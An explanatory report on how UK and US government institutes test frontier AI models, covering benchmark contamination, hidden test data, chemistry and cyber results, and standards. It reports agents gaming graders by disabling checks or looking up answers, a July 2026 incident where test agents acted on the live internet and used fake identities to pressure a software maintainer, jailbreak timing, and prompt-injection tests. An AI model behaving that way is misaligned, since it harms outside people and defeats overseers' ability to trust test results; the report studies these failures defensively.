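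*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AI safety non-profits across the globe have adopted the institute's evaluation tools, though its source for this is the institute's own blog. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made tests that began in 2024 with contributions from UK AISI.

### What a shared tool does for comparability

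Two teams can use the same published questions and get different scores if each writes its own code to ask the questions and mark the answers. With Inspect, they can run the same code and exchange logs to see how each team got its result.

However, the same task can still give different scores. AISI's *inspect_ai*, the reference page for the function that starts an evaluation, lists more than a dozen settings, including the solver and the sandbox. If one team keeps the solver that makes the model criticise its own answer, and another switches to the simplest one, both can truthfully report that they ran the sweater test in Inspect. In 2026, UK AISI found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent could use also changed its measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving. Inspect lets evaluators control these settings, but they still have to agree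 on which ones to use.

Sharing a test can also spread its errors. If a task in the public collection has a wrong answer key, every team that runs it will get the same wrong score, and their agreement may make the score look correct. In the collection's documentation, *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, Generality Labs asks anyone who finds a fault to upload logs that demonstrate it.

### Contaminated tests

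Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, so a test on a public website can accidentally end up in the training data. This training-data contamination is hard to detect from the score alone, because a memorized answer looks the same as one the model worked out.

Contamination can also happen during the test, if a model with internet access looks up the answer. *Background*, part of a 2025 study by the US center (then called CAISI), describes how the company Scale AI caught models doing this. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Writing new questions after a model's training ends prevents contamination during training, but the model can still find the new questions online during the test.

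### NIST's hidden data

In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which addresses both problems by keeping the test data private. According to NIST (2026), participants submit either data or models, and testing takes place in a "sequestered" environment that outsiders cannot see into.

Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can access and a meaningful task to perform on it. In return, they get measurements of how well leading models do that task. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and metrics. The hospital in the earlier example could submit its 200 prescription lists to AITE and find out which model handles them best, without publishing the lists or running the test itself. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category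 for material that is sensitive but not secret.

The first three tasks in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* all involve analysing images. They cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics, and events in public safety video. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks, but in the current phase it will accept only "a very limited number" of additional tests and models. The pace after that depends on NIST's capacity and on how many people take part.

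There are few results so far. AITE launched with results from a single model, and NIST's road map does not include the scores. NIST plans a public leaderboard that will show each model's scores with their uncertainty. It also warns that performance on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones.

Hidden data also has drawbacks. Outsiders found the grading errors in τ-bench because they could inspect its questions, which they could not do for a test in AITE. A hidden test can also become less reliable with repeated use. If a developer submits one version of a model after another and keeps whichever scores best, the developer gradually learns something about the hidden data from the scores, without ever seeing it.

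### DualChem, a government test built by a company

The US center, now called CAISSI, has also worked with Scale AI on hidden questions about chemistry. DualChem, which Scale AI published in October 2026, is the first benchmark from a research agreement the two signed in February 2025.

"Dual-use" knowledge can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The same advice on purifying a compound could help a graduate student with an experiment or help someone make a weapon. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) explains that older safety benchmarks often consist of openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse. DualChem instead has 600 ambiguous questions on areas such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. Chemistry experts wrote the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level expertise reviewed them.

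Scale AI ran more than 30 models on the benchmark. The models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. To measure uplift, Scale AI also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model's help and about 48% with it. The announcement gives no error bar or number of participants, so it is hard to know how far to trust this large gain. The ability that earns a high score makes a model more useful to both students and poisoners, so a high score is neither good nor bad in itself.

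The findings on refusal are more directly relevant to safety. Models often identified a question as potentially dual-use but answered it anyway, and noticing the risk was only weakly linked to refusing. A developer therefore can't assume a model trained to recognise dangerous questions will also decline to answer them. The models' ratings of how serious the potential misuse was also agreed only weakly with those of experts.

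The government chose chemistry as the benchmark's subject, and its experts advised on the scope and question categories, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale AI produced the questions and ran the models. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told FedScoop that the data is "held out" so that models cannot have seen it, and that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

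This arrangement gave the government a test that would have taken a lot of its own chemists' time. But Scale AI also published the scores with its own conclusions, including that refusals alone may not be enough to handle dual-use questions. The company has a commercial interest in the government wanting more tests, because it builds testing systems for governments and private companies, and Fenkell said it could build more benchmarks like DualChem in any field the government cares about. This interest weakens one of the main arguments for government testing, that it should be free of commercial pressure, though it doesn't make the results wrong. The center could address this by having independent chemists re-mark a sample of the answers and publishing how often their marks match the original ones.

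The benchmark also took 20 months to appear after the two sides signed the agreement. At that pace, the government would struggle to replace a test as models become too capable for it.

### Agents that cheat

Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop a model from getting marks without doing the task. In December 2025, the US center published a study of how often this had happened in its own tests of agents. NIST defines cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. Because the definition depends on what the evaluator intended, a model can cheat without breaking any written rule or "knowing" that it is cheating.

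The center found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task. The table shows how often each succeeded.

| Benchmark | Intended task | How agents cheated | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string by solving a security puzzle | Searched the web for the string or a walkthrough | 0.3% |
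| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug from an older version of a program | Looked up a newer version containing the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | As above | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (the center's own version) | Attack a server through one particular flaw | Overloaded the server until it crashed | 4.8% |

These rates are averages over several models, so one model's rate can be higher. The center ran five models on 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that only one, OpenAI's o4-mini, had passed by disabling checks or writing code to suit the tests. It did so on five tasks, which is 0.2% of all the attempts but 1% of its own. The 4.8% on CVE-Bench comes from only 15 tasks, and several models used the same loopholes. Even so, it is larger than many of the gaps between models that developers advertise. If one model cheats and another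 doesn't, their ranking partly reflects the cheating.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a secret string on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, though no guess succeeded. CAISI checked each successful case by hand, so the rates contain few false alarms, but its search may have missed some cheating.

The models in the study are now old, and later evidence is more worrying. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic also made versions of common benchmarks that could not be solved honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

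### How the center searched its logs

A single agent run can produce dozens of pages of text, so people can't read every log. The center had language models read them first. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how it made these reviewers more reliable:

- It began with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every use of a web search. Staff checked what they found and tightened the instructions, which was safer than starting with reviewers that missed things.
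- It used several models and looked closely at the cases where they disagreed, because these often exposed an unclear instruction.
- It told the reviewers whether the agent had succeeded and gave them the intended solution. Without this information, they had often mistaken an honest solution for a shortcut.
- It gave them examples of what to flag and what to ignore, written separately for each benchmark.

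Reading logs also uncovers ordinary faults. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how a team reviewed 6,390 test transcripts and found refusals and problems with tools. A model that refuses to attempt a task gets the same score of zero as one that tries and fails, though a safety tester would draw very different conclusions from the two.

UK AISI and the company Meridian Labs have since built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for such searches. The US center, CAISI, helped design some of its features, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. The two institutes also wrote a joint paper on the method with other evaluators.

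### Closing the loopholes

The center's first remedy was to restrict internet access. Its agents had mostly used the internet to install software, which is legitimate. The center decided to run coding tests fully offline and, in cyber tests, to let agents install software but visit only approved sites.

The center also rewrote its instructions to agents. On CVE-Bench, the old prompt limited agents to the files they were given, although a human security researcher would normally download the target program's source code. The new prompt allows this but forbids looking up other people's attacks on the same flaw, and it specifies that crashing the server by some other means counts as a failure. The center advises evaluators to check the logs for violations, since a model could otherwise gain by ignoring the rules.

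Finally, the center wants benchmark developers to specify what an agent may use. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, though all of them reported their scores under the same benchmark name. It discovered the difference only by reading transcripts the others had posted. A rule in the benchmark's documentation would fix this with little effort, provided evaluators followed it.

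### The July 2026 incident

Cheating in a test usually only makes the score unreliable, but in July 2026, AI agents looking for unintended ways to complete a UK AISI test acted against real people and organisations.

While comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of those runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

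No agent escaped from its sandbox. The institute had built the sandbox to protect its own systems, and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, which is common in tests of what a model can do at its best. The institute had considered the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not reassess that risk quickly enough as models improved.

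There were other mistakes in the set-up. Some of the prompts contained an error that made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's intended scope. That error can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when their instructions were correct. The institute had not explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training would not need the instruction. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute's general security monitoring did not raise an alert until 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

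Private testers have made comparable mistakes. Anthropic reported four incidents in cyber tests that an outside partner had built. Its models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. The testing company Irregular disclosed in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a fictional company name in one of its tests matched a real web domain.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and changed how it runs them. Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, and monitoring has to work in real time so that it can flag or block actions before they do damage. The institute also committed to checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route, and to designing tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber defence agency, supported these changes.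 AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had resumed most of its evaluations by 1 October, but describes the work so far as only a first phase.

Some of this protection was available earlier. The US center had adopted its list of approved sites for cyber tests in 2025, and had pointed out that one of Inspect's sandboxes could enforce such a list. UK AISI was already using detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, but had left the internet open in its cyber tests to make them realistic. A real attacker can use the whole internet, so tests under the new limits may underestimate what a model can do. Results from before and after the change may also not be comparable, even for the same model on the same range.

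## What government tests of frontier models have found

UK AISI published its first broad set of results in December 2025, seven months before its test agents acted against outsiders on the live internet. Before that publication, it had shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The US center, then called CAISI, released a detailed assessment of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. The UK results mostly cover the capabilities of the leading models, while the best-known US results cover how far Chinese models are behind American ones.

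### Two years of tests in one report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 leading models, which it does not name. For most tasks, AISI ran each model ten times and calculated the share of runs that succeeded, then averaged these shares over all the tasks. It computed error bars from the spread between tasks, which is the right method for a claim about similar tasks in general, as in the hospital example.

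AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Apprentice-level tasks require one to three years of experience, and expert-level tasks require at least ten. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level tasks, but by late 2025 they completed about half. The first model that could complete any expert-level task appeared in 2025.

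AISI also measures models' cyber abilities by task length. Experts estimate how long each task would take a person, and AISI finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling every eight months or faster. The doubling time would still be right if the experts overestimated every task by the same factor, but not if they misjudged long tasks more than short ones.

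Scores also depend on how much effort testers put into a model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. After AISI spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With AISI's best scaffold, a model needed about 13% as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to solve a quarter of the tasks.

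For biology and chemistry, AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI reports that models now beat experts by up to 60%. This is relative to the experts' score, so in biology it means a score of about 61%, not 98%. AISI also reports that the best models beat experts by almost 90% at giving advice on failed lab experiments. This is also a relative difference, with the models scoring about 84% and experts 44%.

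A model that answers questions well may still be little help to a beginner, so AISI also measured how much models help non-experts, known as uplift. Non-experts wrote lab instructions for recovering a virus, either with a leading model or with only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rose by a smaller factor than the odds. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), their odds would have been 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of 54%. The low end of the interval would give 41%, still about double the internet group's rate.

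AI graders score AI-written lab instructions out of ten, and a score below five means an essential part is missing. AISI tested some of the instructions in a laboratory to check the scale. A beginner with good instructions may still fail in the lab. AISI says novices in its internal studies have succeeded at hard lab tasks with a model's help, but its report doesn't include their success rates.

AISI measures safeguards by timing how long its own attackers take to get past them. The attackers look for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting a model to answer many kinds of harmful request, and they have found one in every system they tested. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to get answers on biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. A publicly known technique worked on the first model, but the attackers had to invent a new one for the second.

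The roughly 40-fold increase is good evidence that the second developer's defenses took more work to beat. But the comparison covers only two models, in one of the most heavily defended areas, and luck can affect the result of a single search. After a jailbreak is published, other attackers may need only minutes to use it. AISI also found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

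Loss of human control was one of the institute's founding priorities. AISI tested models on 11 simplified tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself across the internet, and the best success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. AISI thought models were unlikely to copy themselves in real conditions. It also searched more than 2,700 test transcripts for models that deliberately underperformed and found none, though its automated monitor could detect only models that wrote down their intention.

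The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents these results as an authoritative picture of what frontier AI systems "can and cannot currently do". The results are much better evidence of what models can do than of what they cannot, because a success proves that a model has an ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt or stopped too early. AISI acknowledges that it may have underestimated the models, partly because it gave them less computing power than they could have used.

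### The first complete attack on a simulated network

Most of the cyber tasks in the 2025 report test one skill at a time. AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can combine skills. On one range in that report, models increasingly captured the easiest of the first three flags but seldom the other two.

A later range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study that reuses data from the range, the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The agent must survey the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and finally extract data from a protected database.

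For this range, AISI reports the average number of steps completed and the share of runs that reach the end. The average gives partial credit, so it can distinguish between two models that never finish. It doesn't measure how much of the difficulty a model has overcome, because one step may be much harder than the ten before it.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level single tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

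Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that The Decoder describes as a simulated industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version of the model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

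The first result on Cooling Tower was a new achievement. It is less certain that the rise from 3 to 6 successful runs out of ten on The Last Ones reflects a real improvement. The standard error of the difference in success rates is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or 21 percentage points, so a rough 95% interval runs from −12 to 72 points. The newer version may have been much better at this range, or the rise may have been due to chance.

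Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company network because they had no defenders and an agent lost nothing by setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after gaining access to them. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduced an open set of cyber ranges in June, suggests what defenders might change. Its agents completed a fair number of realistic attack tasks, but they also entered honeypots (decoy machines) and left signs that a security team could have noticed. Newer models may be stealthier, but a test without defenders can't measure this.

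### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The main difference from The Last Ones is that AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network followed many standard defensive practices, and a model had to discover a weakness that the designers had missed.

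AISI published the results for three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The headline figure of five hours comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much, which is still very little for an attack on a company. AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses about the network, run experiments and build their own tools, which was new in its ranges.

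A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve attempts, so 78% is a reasonable lower limit for this network. We can't compute an error bar for hardened networks in general, because that requires the variation between networks and AISI tested only one. Its designers may have overlooked a weakness that most companies don't have, or one that is nearly universal.

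The test also had a setup error that let the agents start with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). They had no passwords, but they were roughly in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is therefore much better evidence of their ability to move through a network than to break in from outside. The next version will test the two separately.

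Automated security controls were in place, but no security team was watching. The network had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the agents fewer ways in but also less to search through. Internet access was off, unlike in the tests behind the July incident. The developer's cyber safeguards were also off, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the released model.

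AISI says the result should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for the models' abilities, since more time or better prompts could only have helped. But the result is not a minimum success rate against real companies, because an alert security team might have stopped some of these attacks.

Zero Energy had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI had expected it to remain difficult for much longer. It can still be used to compare GPT-6.2 Astra with weaker or slower models by success rate, time or cost, but it can no longer measure improvements in the success rate of the best models. AISI plans to run other companies' models on it, but until then the result cannot be used to compare OpenAI with its competitors.

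### How far open-weight models are behind

Developers of closed models can monitor users and block dangerous requests, but anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The UK's AISI therefore wants to know how soon an open-weight model will match what only closed models can do today. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported this lag in months.

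To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, AISI runs an open-weight model and several older closed models on the same tasks, finds the leading closed model with the closest score, and counts the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026. On 70 short cyber tasks it did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months.

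AISI puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The older estimate comes from internal tests, so outsiders can't see how similar the scores were. The newer one is based on two models, and one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, doesn't fit it very well. On the short tasks, DeepSeek matched a closed model released five months earlier. But on The Last Ones, a cyber range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for cyber attacks, so DeepSeek's lag there was more than seven months.

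AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has more of them. But only 8 of the 70 short tasks are at expert level, and the ranges are closer to a real attack. A model may also stall on a range because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the necessary cyber skills.

A lag in months can also be measured only after an open-weight model catches up, so the lag behind Opus 4.6 is known but the lag behind Mythos Preview is not yet. AISI acknowledges this limit and declines to predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. If open models take longer to make that jump, the gap will widen again, and defenders will have more than 4 to 7 months to prepare.

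### The US assessments of Chinese models

CAISI's September 2025 assessment compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models did better on nearly all of the 19 benchmarks, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* adds that DeepSeek was behind on cost and security.

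The cost finding seems to conflict with the UK results. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both models always solved. Both findings can be right. CAISI tested older DeepSeek models, and its American group included GPT-5-mini, a small, low-priced model. AISI used advertised prices, and its choice of tasks left out the cost of failed attempts. Whether DeepSeek is cheap depends on the task and on which model the buyer would otherwise use.

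To test for censorship, CAISI measured how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. That ratio could mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%, and the second would matter much more to a user. The metric covers only one government's narratives, so it can detect Chinese censorship but can't rank models by overall political bias.

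In 2026, CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and then GLM-5.2. By then it was using more hidden data. For V4 Pro, two of the nine benchmarks were ones that the developer could not have trained on, according to NIST. One was PortBench, CAISI's own test of whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The table gives some of the scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), in percent:

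| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser component) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (partly estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (hidden) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

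GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 6 points on the public coding benchmark and by 36 points on the hidden one, PortBench. One possible reason for the difference is that GLM-5.2 saw the public tasks in training. But the tasks also differ, since PortBench involves rewriting a whole program and the public benchmark involves fixing one bug. All the models also score above 70% on the public benchmark, which leaves less room for a large gap. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a result that Z.ai can't check.

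CAISI used item response theory, a method from the study of school exams, to give each model a single score. The method uses the same equation as the simple GLMM, in which the odds of success depend on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted the equation to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks and rescaled the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it in 10 of 11 attempts.

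On this scale, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In a separate fit for cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The equation assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models. That assumption could fail if a developer concentrates on coding, and the overall figure would then depend on how much coding the benchmarks contained.

CAISI also tested security by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether an agent reading them would obey the attacker instead of its user. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American closed models.

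GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten CAISI tasks that involved building working attacks. This resembles the DualChem finding that a model can recognise a dangerous topic and help anyway. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the test measures willingness to help more than actual danger.

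### Whether the comparisons served policy

Readers have good reasons to check these assessments for political slant. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* explains that the DeepSeek evaluation was part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, which calls for federal evaluations of foreign AI. The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, used the occasion to call reliance on such models "dangerous and shortsighted" (quoted in Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). CAISI also has the task of securing American dominance in standards, and it was evaluating America's main competitor.

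The choice of comparison matters most in the misuse tests. CAISI ran the American models with their developers' filters, and ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) without filters, as a user hosting them privately would. This is realistic, but all the American models in that comparison were closed and all the Chinese ones were open-weight, so the results don't separate the effect of country of origin from that of open weights. An American open-weight model might have done just as badly.

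The figures themselves look more solid. On the maths benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, which raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5 to 10%. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It reported GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking as well as its failures, and it didn't include a censorship test. An agency trying to make the model look bad would probably have done some of this differently.

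The best support for CAISI's findings comes from the UK institute, which used different cyber tasks and also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, four months behind. By contrast, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These results don't contradict CAISI's, because CAISI tested other skills, such as turning a known vulnerability into a working attack. But they do show that "behind in cyber" was too broad a conclusion to draw from CAISI's tests.

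The two institutes worked separately when they reached agreement on GLM-5.2, but NIST notes that they have also tested models jointly. They began in late 2024 with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and o1 from OpenAI. Joint tests are more useful for comparing methods and save a developer from answering two rounds of questions, but separate tests check results better because institutes that share tasks and software can also share mistakes.

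### Which results outsiders could repeat

An outside team would need the tasks, the model and the settings to repeat any of these tests, and few of the results come with all three.

| Result | Main metric | Could outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Trends Report | Success rate by difficulty; score relative to experts; hours to jailbreak | Mostly not: AISI keeps many tasks private and does not name the models |
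| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Steps completed; share of runs finished | Not in full: a paper describes the range, but Anthropic had not released the model to the public |
| Zero Energy | Share of runs finished; median time and cost | No: the range is private and the public can't get the models without safeguards |
| Open-weight lag | Months between releases of models with similar scores | In part: anyone can download the open models, but AISI's tasks are private |
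| GLM-5.2 assessment | Benchmark scores; estimated ability; rates of hijacking and refusal | Largely for GLM-5.2's own scores on public benchmarks; not for PortBench or the hijacking and misuse tests |

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 comes closest to being repeatable. It gives the model's settings, the agent software and the token budgets, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. The results for the American models in the comparison are harder to repeat, because CAISI tested the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off.

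The reasons for secrecy are mostly good. Published tasks end up in training data, and a published method for testing biological misuse might help somebody commit it. But secrecy also means that readers have to trust the institutes on their most alarming results. AgentCyberRange partly solves this problem for cyber tests, because any laboratory can run its open ranges. If a model that beats Zero Energy did badly on them, outsiders would have a reason to ask why.

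### What the tests changed

The UK government (2025) said the institute was "already helping companies identify and fix vulnerabilities" before their systems came into wide use. That is the government's account of its own institute's work, but there is also evidence from a developer. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that CAISI had found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and said it had fixed them within one business day. Fixes like these are the most direct effect a test can have, and OpenAI's account is easier to trust because the company had no obvious reason to advertise its own flaws. The product was already on the market, though, so the case does not show that testing before release prevented anything.

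The effect on GPT-6.2 Astra is less clear. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November 2026. On 17 November, OpenAI published safety documentation that rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's framework. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI said it launched the model with tighter safeguards after AISI's test, along with extra vetting for users who wanted broader access. Given the order of events, the test could have influenced the launch, but OpenAI may have already decided, since it had said of an earlier Astra model, before launch, that it could not rule out the Critical level.

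AISI said its results supported the rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach the Critical level by devising and carrying out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence for most of that definition. But the agents began with a partial foothold and faced no human defenders, so calling the attacks "end-to-end" and the targets "hardened" slightly overstates the result. A government test also challenges a company less when it confirms the company's own high rating than when it contradicts a low one, and this case does not show how OpenAI would have reacted to a contradiction.

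The Zero Energy result prompted the National Cyber Security Centre to urge organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported the next day. This was only advice, and it came from an agency that had helped with the range. Still, informing other parts of government is one of the institute's main jobs, and here it did so immediately and publicly.

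The tests' effects on ministers are much harder to trace. The US Commerce Secretary's warning about DeepSeek followed directly from a test, but it imposed no restrictions, and his government had wanted to compete with Chinese AI before CAISI tested anything. Britain's institute shared most of its early results privately. Ministers may have acted on some of them, but outsiders can't tell which decisions the tests changed.

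## How test methods become national, European and international standards

NIST's draft advice is to give every score an error bar, but following it is voluntary. If every evaluator did, the hospital choosing between two vendors could see at once that a 3-point lead might be luck. For that to happen, the rule has to move from one laboratory's practice into a document that vendors can't ignore. The table shows the possible steps and how far the error-bar rule has progressed.

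| Step | Who decides | How long it takes | Where the error-bar rule stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | NIST, after public comment | Draft in January 2026, no final version listed by early December | In the draft |
| Zero draft | NIST, after public comment | 16 months from launch to the first draft on any topic | Probably left out, since the testing draft will avoid specific methods |
| International standard | National standards bodies, by ballot | Usually years | Could fit into several unfinished documents |
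| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, then the European Commission | 41 months for the first one | No accuracy standard has legal effect yet |
| Purchase contract | The buyer | As long as the contract takes | Any buyer could demand it now |

A regulation can require a test method that hasn't gone through every step of standardization, and a buyer can require one that has gone through none. NIST can publish guidelines, but it can't make them consensus standards by itself. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) explains that government agencies are only one of many groups taking part in the American system.

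### Zero drafts

NIST started its zero drafts project in March 2025 to give standards organisations a nearly complete text to begin from. People had told the agency that AI standards were urgent and that a much wider range of experts should help write them. These goals conflict because every new group brings comments that somebody has to resolve, so NIST collects comments before the formal procedure starts.

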